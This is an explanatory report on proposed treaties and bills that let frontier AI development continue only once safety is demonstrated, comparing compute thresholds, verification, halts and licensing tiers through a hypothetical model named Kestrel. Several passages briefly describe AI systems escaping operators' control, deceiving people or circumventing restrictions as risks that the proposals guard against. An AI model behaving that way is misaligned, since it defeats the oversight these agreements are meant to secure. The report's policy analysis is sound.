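# International agreements that permit AI development conditional on demonstrated safety

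## What a safety-conditional agreement is

A safety-conditional agreement is an international agreement that lets states or companies develop artificial intelligence past a set level only after someone has shown that doing so is safe. It is a middle option between banning advanced AI and not limiting it at all. No such agreement is known to be in force as of December 2026, though researchers have drafted several. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed the proposals published since 2023 in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and added their own "conditional" treaty. It would require developers who exceed a certain amount of computation to submit their models, information security and governance to audit. A network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could pause any project whose risks it found unacceptable.

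### Frontier models, compute and alignment

These agreements target frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Which models qualify changes quickly, so a treaty needs a rule for identifying them rather than a fixed list. Most drafts base the rule on training compute, the total number of calculations used to make a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. The total for a training run is the number of chips multiplied by the rate each chip sustains and the duration of the run. A cluster of 50,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations per second for 90 days, performs roughly 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

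Compute appeals to treaty drafters because a model's abilities tend to rise with the compute used to train it (the "scaling laws"), and because inspectors can count chips, which are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain. The European Union's AI Act already uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for models it treats as a systemic risk, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10^26. The international proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed mostly set lower thresholds, from 10^21 to 10^25. This ten-thousandfold range suggests there is little agreement about where danger begins.

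Compute is only a first filter for risk. Better algorithms reach the same ability with fewer operations, so any fixed compute threshold becomes outdated, and some researchers want to revise it every couple of months. People also disagree about whether to count only the initial training or also the later refinement and day-to-day running of the model. The alternative is a capability threshold, which is a stated ability such as automating AI research. This is closer to what people fear, but a model's abilities can't be measured before it exists, and forecasts of them are unreliable.

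A model's capabilities are separate from how it will use them. An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching. That last condition is awkward for a treaty because testers can observe a model's behaviour only during tests and have to infer how it behaves otherwise.

### Verification between states that distrust each other

A government that holds its own developers back will want to know that its rivals are doing the same. Verification lets each party gain that confidence without relying on the other's word. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses the United States and China as its example and assumes that any cheater will be a state with ample money and skill. It covers three tasks: locating AI chips, confirming that known chips are not running a forbidden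 training run, and confirming that a model's test results are genuine.

The second task is largely a matter of accounting for chip-hours. The 90-day run described above uses 108 million. A country with 100,000 declared chips has about 876 million a year, so if inspectors could account for nine-tenths of them, the remaining 88 million would be too few for a hidden run of that size at the same efficiency. To account for the hours, a data centre would keep a register of its work, and a verifier would re-run samples of it on machines that both sides trust. The method misses undeclared chips, and it becomes less reliable if better algorithms reduce the hours a violation needs or if developers spread one run over many small sites.

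Testing another country's model is harder. The verifier must know that the model being tested is the one in use, and neither side wants to expose its secrets. Secure hardware may eventually deal with both problems. The tests must also give meaningful results, and Scher and Thiergart considered the science of evaluation too young to ensure this for many important properties. They thought an ideal agreement might rest on international approval of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated limit in a stated setting. They found that goal too hard to discuss given the field's understanding of safety at the time, so they analysed limits on compute instead. Much of the argument over safety-conditional agreements is about whether treaty drafters can avoid falling back on compute limits too.

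### The five parts, with an example

A workable agreement of this kind has to specify what threshold triggers it, what condition a developer must meet, what evidence counts, who decides whether the condition is met, and what follows from that decision. As a hypothetical example of how these work, suppose a developer in a member state plans to train a model named Kestrel on the 50,000-chip cluster above, using a total of 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

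The treaty sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Kestrel's planned total exceeds this, so the developer must notify the authorities before training starts. Because there is nothing to test at that point, the treaty lets training run up to the threshold, which Kestrel reaches around day 58, and requires a stop there for examination. If the treaty used a capability threshold instead, repeated tests would be needed during training to detect the crossing.

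The safety condition is the clause that sets out what the developer must show before continuing. Kestrel's condition is that the finished model must not give an amateur serious help in making a biological weapon or escape its operators' control. The drafters also have to assign the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues contrast two positions on this. The researcher Luca Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove a model dangerous, so he looks for tests that would persuade them. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have drafted treaties themselves, want developers to supply affirmative evidence of safety. The difference matters most when the tests are inconclusive, which may be often, because Kestrel would then resume training only if the burden of proof were on policymakers.

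**Evidence.** The treaty accepts capability tests by outside examiners and inspections of the developer's security, but not the developer's own claims of safety that others cannot check. The examiners find that Kestrel would be little help to an amateur working with a pathogen. That is fairly good evidence on the first limb, since a model that fails a well-made test of a dangerous skill probably lacks the skill. Passing such a test is weaker evidence of danger, because a model that answers biology questions well cannot necessarily help anyone build a weapon. On the second limb, the examiners find that Kestrel is very good at AI research and at operating computers unsupervised. The developer can therefore no longer argue that the model is incapable of causing trouble, and has to argue that it is aligned or that the surrounding controls would hold if it were not. Capability tests do not settle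 either claim. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the bodies that might run them, said in 2024 that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe. Treaty drafters could instead make permission depend on the developer's conduct. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) takes this approach, arguing that outsiders can verify and audit constraints on how companies develop and deploy a model. However, a well-run process is still only indirect evidence about the resulting model.

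The **judge** decides whether the developer has demonstrated safety. Kestrel's home government has the easiest access to the model but also an interest in approving it. A rival government has an interest in refusing, and the developer will not want to give it the model. In this example, the home country's safety institute examines the file, and institutes from two other member states review its decision. Drafters could instead give the decision to a single international agency or to a vote of the member states.

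**Consequence.** If Kestrel had met the condition, the developer could have finished the training run. The institutes are not satisfied that it meets the second part, so training stops, the model stays in a secured data centre, and the developer may return with new evidence. The treaty must also say what happens to a developer that continues anyway, and to a state that allows it. Finally, it must say whether approval covers only Kestrel, as a licence would, or raises the limit for all developers. A clause that raises the limit for all is a relaxation condition, meaning a condition that, once met, raises or lifts a limit already in force.

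### Caps, if-then commitments and pledges

An unconditional cap sets a threshold and a consequence for crossing it, which applies whatever evidence a developer presents. One draft in the review by Scholefield and colleagues prohibits anyone from training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so Kestrel would never start. The parties can still revise the threshold, but that is a political decision and doesn't entitle any developer to an exception. A cap is much easier to verify than a safety condition, because the verifier only has to measure computation and doesn't have to assess the model's properties.

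An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model gains a stated capability, the developer will put stated safeguards in place before going further. Several AI companies have written their own safety policies in this form. For example, a commitment might say that if Kestrel can seriously help an amateur with a biological weapon, the developer must first protect the model against theft to a named standard and block requests for such help. Until a test shows the capability, the promise requires little beyond continued testing. Once a test shows it, the developer only has to complete the listed measures. A safety-conditional agreement requires more, because the developer must show that the result is safe, whatever measures that takes.

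An if-then commitment becomes a safety condition when its "then" clause requires the developer to demonstrate acceptable risk. A clause that lists specific safeguards is practical to enforce because an inspector can check whether each one is in place. But it relies on advance guesses that tests will reveal the capability that triggers the safeguards in time, and that those safeguards will be enough for it.

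A voluntary pledge may contain a safety condition as strict as any treaty's, but the company that makes the pledge judges its own compliance and can withdraw. One example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, a set of voluntary commitments to safety practices. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general.) Two weeks earlier, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had argued that isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied voluntary pauses would not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). His objection applies to most kinds of pledge. A company that slows down alone loses ground to competitors and cannot tell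 whether they will follow.

### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

Any agreement meant to bind frontier development would need the United States and China, which have so far agreed only to talk. President Trump and President Xi met in Washington in September 2026 and set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. They also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) described the summit as producing no major breakthroughs. The opinion piece *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) argued that the channel was less substantial than its name suggested, because for now it was just an open line between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, with no standing technical body to support it.

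The dialogue could still help a later agreement. Before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). States that mean to judge each other's evidence would need some shared methods. The Shenzhen meeting had mixed results. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on minimum guardrails for AI safety but did not specify them. On the same day, 19 November, Trump publicly rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*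 that Washington would also press the other G20 members, ahead of their December summit in Miami, to create no new AI oversight bodies.

Other governments have gone further, at least in writing. On 9 November President Macron of France hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including Britain, Japan and Canada, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. By 23 November Macron put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign at the launch. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) notes that the declaration contains no shared risk limits.

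The Paris Call does not fully specify the five parts. It sets no threshold. For evidence, developers promise to support testing by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", but the text does not specify who decides when testing is appropriate. It relies on national authorities, and the safety standards they set or recognise, for the role of judge. Developers also commit to mechanisms for shutting their models down, including during training. This is the closest the text comes to a consequence, but it does not specify what finding would oblige anyone to use them.

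Guterres made the broadest request on 23 November, at the close of a UN summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. He asked member states to spend no more than a year developing a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). His outline, in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), covers shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models. He also said that AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety". This is close to the principle of a safety-conditional agreement, but the outline gives no threshold and no consequence for a model that fails. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported that he told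 the Security Council the next day that states should agree on common methods to evaluate and verify risks. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will be in office for most of the year he asked for.

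## Halts that last until safety is shown

Guterres asked governments for a framework and left its terms to them. Some researchers and legislators have written their own. The strictest proposals prohibit developing AI beyond a set limit until someone has shown that going further is safe, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue.

Four proposals for a halt that lasts until safety is shown have appeared since 2024: two proposed treaties, a short public statement and a bill in the US Congress. The treaties and the bill give far more detail on how the halt would work than on how it would end.

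### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposed a treaty in 2024 under which signatories, including at least the United States and China, would halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. Barten wanted the national AI safety institutes to set that threshold because they already know how to test models and, as public bodies, are independent of the mostly private laboratories.

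Nothing would change below that line. Barten thought that all AI at the time was far below it, and he exempted single-purpose systems such as climate models or programs that search for new medicines. A laboratory near the line could still train a general model if it showed a regulator that the risk of losing control of the model was below, say, 0.002% a year. He took the figure from the risk that society accepts for nuclear reactors.

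This is the only numerical safety condition in the four designs. It is unclear whether anyone could show that a risk is this small, but the number makes it possible to calculate how much risk the treaty would tolerate. The limit of 0.002%, or one in 50,000, applies to each model, so the total risk grows with the number of models. If regulators approved 100 models, each ran for ten years exactly at the limit, and failures were independent, the chance of losing control of at least one would be 1 − (1 − 0.00002)^1000, or about 2%. To hold the total risk steady, a treaty would have to cap the number of models or lower the limit for each model as more were approved.

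Barten built the condition around control because he doubted that alignment would be enough. Alignment research had moved more slowly than AI, people disagree about which values a system should follow, and one well-behaved system does not stop somebody else from building a dangerous one. He also thought an immediate worldwide pause would be hard to win support for, since it might last for years before any danger arrived and would hold back useful technology. Even so, he wanted the rules in place early, in case a breakthrough made it possible to train a dangerous system within a few months.

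One objection is that this approach lets developers race until they are close to the line and then relies on them to stop. The objection is fair, because the halt begins only when the institutes notice that the line is near, and the capability tests they would use may miss what a model can do.

The 2025 version, by Scholefield and colleagues including Barten, partly answers this objection. It replaces closeness to loss of control with a compute threshold, and a developer can calculate before training starts whether a model will exceed it. Above the threshold, it requires audits of models, security and governance, which partly make up for each other's gaps. Good test results offer little protection if a thief can copy the model and retrain it, and security doesn't help much if managers ignore the test results.

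The terms for ending a halt also changed. In 2024 the laboratory had to show that its risk was below a set figure. In 2025 the institutes may pause development if they judge the risks "unacceptable", which gives them much more discretion. When the evidence is inconclusive, the earlier treaty keeps a project near the limit stopped, while the later one appears to let it continue until the institutes find the risks unacceptable. This probably makes the later version easier for governments to accept, but it also makes the halt weaker.

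Another proposal in the 2025 review, by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues, is closer to Barten's original. It would prohibit development above an "unacceptable risk" threshold until "adequate safety and control mechanisms become available", so when the prohibition ends would depend on what counts as "adequate".

### A US–Chinese halt on larger training runs

Barten would wait to halt development until AI came near the danger, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes stopping well before then. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and define artificial superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They think nobody, including regulators and any international standards body, knows how to align such a system,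 so a licensing authority would have no sound basis for granting a licence. They concede that bans are not usually the best way to handle a dangerous technology, but argue that superintelligence is an exception because people could not recover from a failure.

Their agreement sorts new training runs by compute. It bans runs above 10^24 FLOP, the "Strict Threshold". Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring by the coalition of member states. Smaller runs need neither. The Kestrel run from the previous section, at 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, is 160 times the Strict Threshold. Its 50,000-chip cluster would pass 10^22 FLOP in a little over eight minutes and 10^24 in about 14 hours.

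The limit is also below the training compute of models that people already use. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. The agreement would let people keep using existing models but would stop developers from training new ones at that scale. The drafters set the limit low because nobody knows how much compute produces a dangerous model, and they consider a threshold that is too high far more harmful than one that is too low.

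A low threshold makes verification harder, because a violation needs less hardware. At the chip speed assumed for Kestrel, about 320 chips running for 90 days would reach 10^24 FLOP, so inspectors would have to find clusters far smaller than a frontier data centre. The drafters want intelligence agencies and police to locate existing chips through supply-chain records, power consumption, informants and challenge inspections (short-notice inspections of sites that another party suspects). Members would then consolidate the chips into monitored facilities and track new ones from the factory. Monitors there would first check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones.

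The agreement also restricts research, since better algorithms would make the compute limits less effective. It covers work on algorithms that advances AI toward superintelligence and work that would undermine verification, which might include ways to train large models on hardware that inspectors do not track. Members would check compliance through methods such as interviews and whistleblowers. This is likely to be the weakest part of the verification system, because a few researchers can keep a new algorithm in their heads, leaving inspectors nothing to count.

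The United States and China would form an Executive Council to govern the agreement, and could admit other powerful states later. A technical body would coordinate restrictions and verification. Outsiders would face export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, sanctions and visa bans, and members would disrupt a project aimed at superintelligence if necessary. The drafters insist on a worldwide halt because they estimate that an American pause alone would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years.

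They do not expect governments to adopt all this at once. They admit that the political will does not exist, and they propose building slowly, in stages, from present conditions to the full agreement. They also acknowledge that the halt would forgo useful capabilities, give up the American lead in AI, risk leaking secrets through inspections and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse.

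The paper gives several different conditions for ending the halt. In the abstract, the halt lasts until AI development "can proceed without these risks", which include misuse and geopolitical instability as well as extinction from misaligned AI. Elsewhere it lasts until superintelligence "can be developed safely", until "catastrophic risks are mitigated", or for as long as it takes "to solve critical alignment challenges". Solving alignment would meet the last of these conditions but not the one in the abstract, because an aligned model still obeys whoever controls it, including a terrorist or an aggressive government. Scher and colleagues say the halt could last decades.

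The evidence for lifting the halt would also be hard to produce while the halt lasts. Scher and colleagues expect the toughest alignment problems to appear only in very capable systems, when people could no longer recover from a mistake. Researchers under the agreement would have to study those problems on weaker models and argue that the results carry over. If the drafters are right about where the hard problems lie, even a long record of success on permitted models would be weak evidence about the forbidden ones. The members could still end the halt through a council decision to raise the compute thresholds, which the agreement allows them to change after it takes effect, but the new thresholds would not show what the council had learned about safety.

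### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Statement on Superintelligence is a short public appeal from October 2025. Its signatories, who include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control. They also require "strong public buy-in". The statement includes no verification system or compute figure. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), an explanatory note to a US bill, quotes its central sentence.

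The same note quotes a 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. By 2025 the signatories had set no end date for the halt and instead made lifting it depend on what scientists and the public come to think.

The scientific half of the condition refers to expert opinion about safety rather than to a test result or a safety case. Where no accepted test exists, the agreement of many independent experts may be the best evidence available, and it is harder for one company to manufacture. But the Statement does not specify how much agreement counts as broad or which scientists' opinions matter. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, cited by Scher and colleagues, 38% of respondents put at least a 10% chance on an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI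 came to outperform people at every task. Most people would not call that a consensus on safety. It is less clear whether they would if the figure fell to 15%, or if the remaining doubters were the specialists in alignment.

Public buy-in is a different kind of requirement because it concerns consent. The public might not want a superintelligent system even if it were perfectly controllable, for instance because it would put most people out of work. Under the Statement, the prohibition would then remain in place. A government could measure buy-in through opinion polls, a referendum or an ordinary vote in parliament, and these could easily produce different results.

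The words "not lifted before" also forbid lifting the prohibition early but do not require anyone to lift it once scientists and the public are satisfied. This hardly matters for an appeal, but a treaty with the same wording would give a developer no right to proceed, even if the experts were satisfied.

The data centre bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 25 March (U.S. Senate, 2026) would stop the construction of new AI data centres until Congress passes legislation that protects the public from the dangers of AI. Passing that legislation would end the moratorium, whether or not scientists had learned anything new about safety.

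### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders went further in September 2026 with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which he sponsored with Representative Greg Casar. The bill is a proposal for domestic law, but it would also require the United States to pursue agreements to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that a bill in Britain also seeks a ban. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) described the American bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

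The Act contains a permanent ban, a temporary pause and a ban on systems with certain warning signs, and safety evidence has a different role in each.

The permanent ban applies to superintelligence itself, which the sponsors redefined within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary that accompanied Sanders and Casar's announcement on 3 September, included systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The bill introduced on 23 September covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The bill also covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A model that equalled people at many tasks but surpassed them at few would have met the summary's definition but not the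 bill's. Because the ban is permanent, only Congress could lift it, by changing the law, even if a developer showed that its system was safe.

The pause would start at once and apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. Stan reports that it would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. This condition is administrative, since the department could hire its staff and publish its rules without anyone having shown that any model is safe. A Congress that refused to fund the posts could also prolong the pause indefinitely. Evidence about particular models would matter only after the pause, when companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that they would also have to submit plans before development and obtain approval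 before public deployment.

The third prohibition may leave them with little to submit. Reason's critical article *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to circumvent restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call reports that the list also includes the capacity to deceive humans, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to modify its own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed even one of the six, including for use inside the company.

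The sponsors say current models can already hack into computers and automate research. Reason also cites a November 2026 estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because the company uses AI in its research. If the bill became law as described, the leading models would therefore stay illegal after the pause ended. Charters would be available only for models trained on more than 10^25 operations that had none of the six traits, and there may be no such models at the frontier now. The METR estimate is also a problem for the proposal by Scher and colleagues, who wanted their halt in place before AI could automate AI research.

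A developer might still make a model legal again by removing the dangerous capability, and the sponsors want the new department to supervise such removals. This would be what this report calls a capability cap, because the developer would have to show that the capability was gone. A convincing argument that it was harmless in that model would not help.

Reason objects that the bill punishes systems for what they could do, before they have done any harm. Supporters of a halt would agree that it does, but argue that waiting for harm makes no sense if the first serious harm might be irreversible. The objection is stronger against the breadth of the list. Almost any capable general model can deceive someone, so a ban triggered by that trait would reach far beyond systems likely to become superintelligent.

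Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. In a podcast interview linked by Reason, he said such AI should not go unchecked "until we have better control on the situation". A restriction with that condition could end, unlike a permanent ban, but so far the condition is only a remark from an interview.

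### What each design requires at the exit

The table compares the designs on the five parts of an agreement. The two versions of the Conditional AI Safety Treaty have separate rows because they differ on nearly every part.

| Design | Threshold | Condition for going on | Evidence | Judge | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty, 2024 | AI too close to loss of control | Risk below a figure such as 0.002% a year | The laboratory's demonstration | Safety institutes set the line; a regulator approves exceptions | States halt unsafe training |
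| Conditional AI Safety Treaty, 2025 | A compute threshold | Risks that are not "unacceptable" | Audits of models, security and governance | Network of safety institutes | Institutes may pause development |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP, plus restricted research | Superintelligence "can be developed safely" | Progress on alignment and other risks | Executive Council, at first the United States and China | Prohibition, backed by sanctions and disruption |
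| Statement on Superintelligence | Development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public buy-in | Opinion among scientists and the public | Nobody named | Prohibition |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence or a precursor trait; 10^25 operations for the pause | None for the permanent ban; a staffed department with rules for the pause | Plans and model reviews, after the pause | Congress for the ban; the new department for charters | Up to 20 years in prison; a "corporate death penalty" |

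Suppose Kestrel's developer returns in 2031 with a new training method and an argument that the finished model would be aligned, which most outside reviewers find persuasive. Under Barten's 2024 treaty, the developer would have to use that argument to show that the risk was below one in 50,000 a year. Under the 2025 treaty, the institutes would decide whether the remaining risk was unacceptable, and two institutes could read the same audits and disagree without either making a mistake.

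Under the agreement by Scher and colleagues, Washington and Beijing would decide. Kestrel exceeds the Strict Threshold, so the council would have to raise the limit, presumably for other developers too, and one good argument about one model might not justify that. Under the Statement, the reviewers' opinion would count towards a consensus, but no one would be responsible for declaring that consensus had been reached, and the public would still have to agree. The Act would be the least flexible. Kestrel is very good at AI research, so it would probably have a precursor trait, and the alignment argument would be irrelevant.

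Better drafting could fix some of this, for example by naming the body that declares a consensus or stating whether "safely" covers misuse. But nobody has built a superintelligent system or knows how to align one, so nobody can yet specify the measurements that would prove it safe, and a precise test written today might well be the wrong one.

Loose wording also helps politically by letting people with different worries support the same halt. Scher and colleagues welcome this. They point out that a halt would also help against mass unemployment, misuse and geopolitical instability, so people who don't care about misalignment may still support it. The halt's supporters would then disagree about when to lift it. A government that joined because it feared mass unemployment would have no reason to end the halt once researchers solved alignment.

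## Licensing tiers and certified states

The halts described so far set a single threshold beyond which nearly everyone must stop. Other designs have tiers, in which small training runs are unrestricted, larger ones need a licence, and the largest may take place only in an international laboratory, or not at all. Most of these tiered designs date from 2023 and 2024. Under a related design from the same period, national regulators oversee the models and are themselves examined.

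### Ladders of thresholds

Miotti (2023) drafted one of the simplest tiered systems in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. The treaty would set a "Danger Threshold" at 10^21 FLOP and a "Moratorium Threshold" at 10^24 FLOP. Between the two, each state would require developers to show that they follow appropriate rules, such as security requirements, risk assessments and outside audits. Above the upper threshold, the treaty would ban developing, possessing or using a system for civilian or military purposes. Members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds, which Miotti expected to fall over time.

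*Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), a policy paper for that year's AI Safety Summit in Britain, proposes reserving the top tier, work above 10^24 FLOP, for a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that matches people across a wide range of intellectual tasks.) MAGIC would also set the thresholds and certify the national regulators in charge of the middle tier.

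Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation reserves AI development above 10^23 FLOP for a joint laboratory, according to the review by Scholefield and colleagues. The treaty also sets the unconditional cap of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP mentioned earlier, which applies even to the laboratory.

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) grades systems by risk instead of compute. Low-risk AI would need no international rules, and higher-risk AI would need a licence under common safety standards. Only a joint laboratory could develop systems whose risk is above a "tolerable" level but below the "unacceptable" level, where the prohibition described earlier begins.

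The last column of the table applies each ladder to Kestrel, the hypothetical run of 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP on 50,000 chips.

| Design | Licence needed | Joint laboratory only | Forbidden to all | When a company must stop Kestrel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, treaty | 10^21 to 10^24 FLOP | None | Above 10^24 | After about 14 hours |
| Miotti, policy paper | From a danger threshold up to 10^24 | Above 10^24 | None | After about 14 hours |
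| Bilge's treaty | None | 10^23 to 2.5 × 10^25 | Above 2.5 × 10^25 | After about 83 minutes |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | Higher-risk AI | Very high-risk AI | Extreme-risk AI, for now | Once assessors rate it very high-risk |

### One run, step by step

Suppose Kestrel's home country has adopted the treaty's thresholds and the policy paper's institutions. The cluster performs 2 × 10^19 operations per second, so Kestrel would exceed the free tier's limit after 50 seconds. The developer therefore needs a licence before switching on the cluster, and it applies for one from a national regulator that MAGIC has certified.

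The two documents differ in what the regulator must ask for. Miotti's treaty requires the developer to show that it complies with the rules, which is mostly a matter of security and paperwork. A developer could submit a valid audit report, security certificate and risk assessment for a model that turns out to be dangerous.

The policy paper goes further, requiring enough affirmative evidence of safety to convince the regulator that the risk of human extinction is acceptably low. Miotti's examples include evidence that the developer understands how the model reaches its conclusions, that the model cannot deceive people on its own initiative, and that bypassing its safeguards would cost an attacker more than, say, $100,000. A regulator could estimate this cost by hiring people to attack the model, but the result would only concern misuse. Deception is a question of alignment, and Miotti concedes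 that experts do not know how to show affirmative safety.

This gap matters less for small models. At the speed assumed for Kestrel's chips, one chip would reach 10^21 FLOP in 29 days. A developer working at that scale could point out how little its model can do, and the regulator would probably grant the licence on that evidence.

Kestrel reaches 10^24 FLOP after about 14 hours, and the company must then stop training. The national regulator cannot extend the licence, however good the company's safety evidence is. The highest licensing tier therefore caps capability for companies, using compute as a proxy.

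The treaty lets an international agency, which the members undertake to negotiate, lift the moratorium if the agency acquires compelling evidence that it can safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence. This condition is about safety, but it doesn't suit the threshold, because a harmless model trained with 10^25 FLOP would have to wait for proof that far more capable systems are safe. A separate article bans human-level AI and superintelligence outright and has no clause for ending the ban, so members would also have to change that article before anyone could build such systems.

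### The joint laboratory

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) would let only MAGIC take a project like Kestrel further. MAGIC would be the world's only advanced AI facility, cut off from the internet and located somewhere neutral, such as Singapore. It would start with models at the level of GPT-4 rather than resume the company's run, and would try to build "provably safe" models of equal ability. If it succeeded, it would slowly move on to more capable models, and if it failed, it would stop and wait for new evidence or breakthroughs.

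This is the strictest safety condition on any of the compute ladders. It also applies to a builder that has less reason to hurry because it has no competitors. However, Hausenloy and colleagues had little empirical evidence for the safer kinds of system they hoped MAGIC would invent, and they conceded that the research could be slow. In the policy paper, Miotti leaves the decision to go further to world leaders and MAGIC's own researchers, so the builder would help judge its own work.

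One objection is that a run above 10^24 FLOP, if too dangerous for a company, may be too dangerous for MAGIC too, because a system capable of escaping human control doesn't become harmless when an international body builds it. Supporters can fairly answer that a monopoly is free to stop when the results look bad, whereas a company in a race may feel unable to. That addresses recklessness, but a careful laboratory could still misunderstand what it had built. Bilge's ceiling limits the damage from such a mistake by stopping the laboratory at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Under a later draft treaty, If Anyone Builds It's *Article IV*, the council can authorise individual exceptions by a two-thirds vote.

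Another problem is that MAGIC may have to keep some of its research secret. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that it might find ways to get the same ability from smaller models, and that anyone who applied those methods to the largest models could make them much more powerful. They therefore want MAGIC to vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member states. The laboratory would then have to withhold some of the benefits it had promised, which are the main reason for states to join. The designers expect to begin with narrow scientific systems, for example in medicine, whose results are easier to share.

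Other proposed joint laboratories have different aims. The open letter *Urging an International AI Treaty* calls for a "CERN for AI Safety" to pool safety research while governments gradually lower the compute thresholds. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) proposes that countries other than the United States and China develop frontier AI together. It notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in such countries. That laboratory would try to keep up with the frontier, so it would add a competitor to the race unless everyone else were limited.

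### The 2023 thresholds and the models of 2026

The drafts' compute thresholds are far below current practice. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, put frontier training runs at 10^26 FLOP in September 2024. That was 100 times the Moratorium Threshold and 100,000 times the Danger Threshold. Developers seldom publish their training compute, so any figure for 2026 is a guess. If the largest runs had grown threefold a year since Belfield's estimate, they would now use about 10^27 FLOP, 40 times Bilge's ceiling.

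Miotti's treaty would be especially disruptive if states adopted it unchanged today, because it bans possessing or using a system above the Moratorium Threshold as well as developing one. It would become illegal to run DeepSeek-R1, which people could keep under the halt that Scher and colleagues propose.

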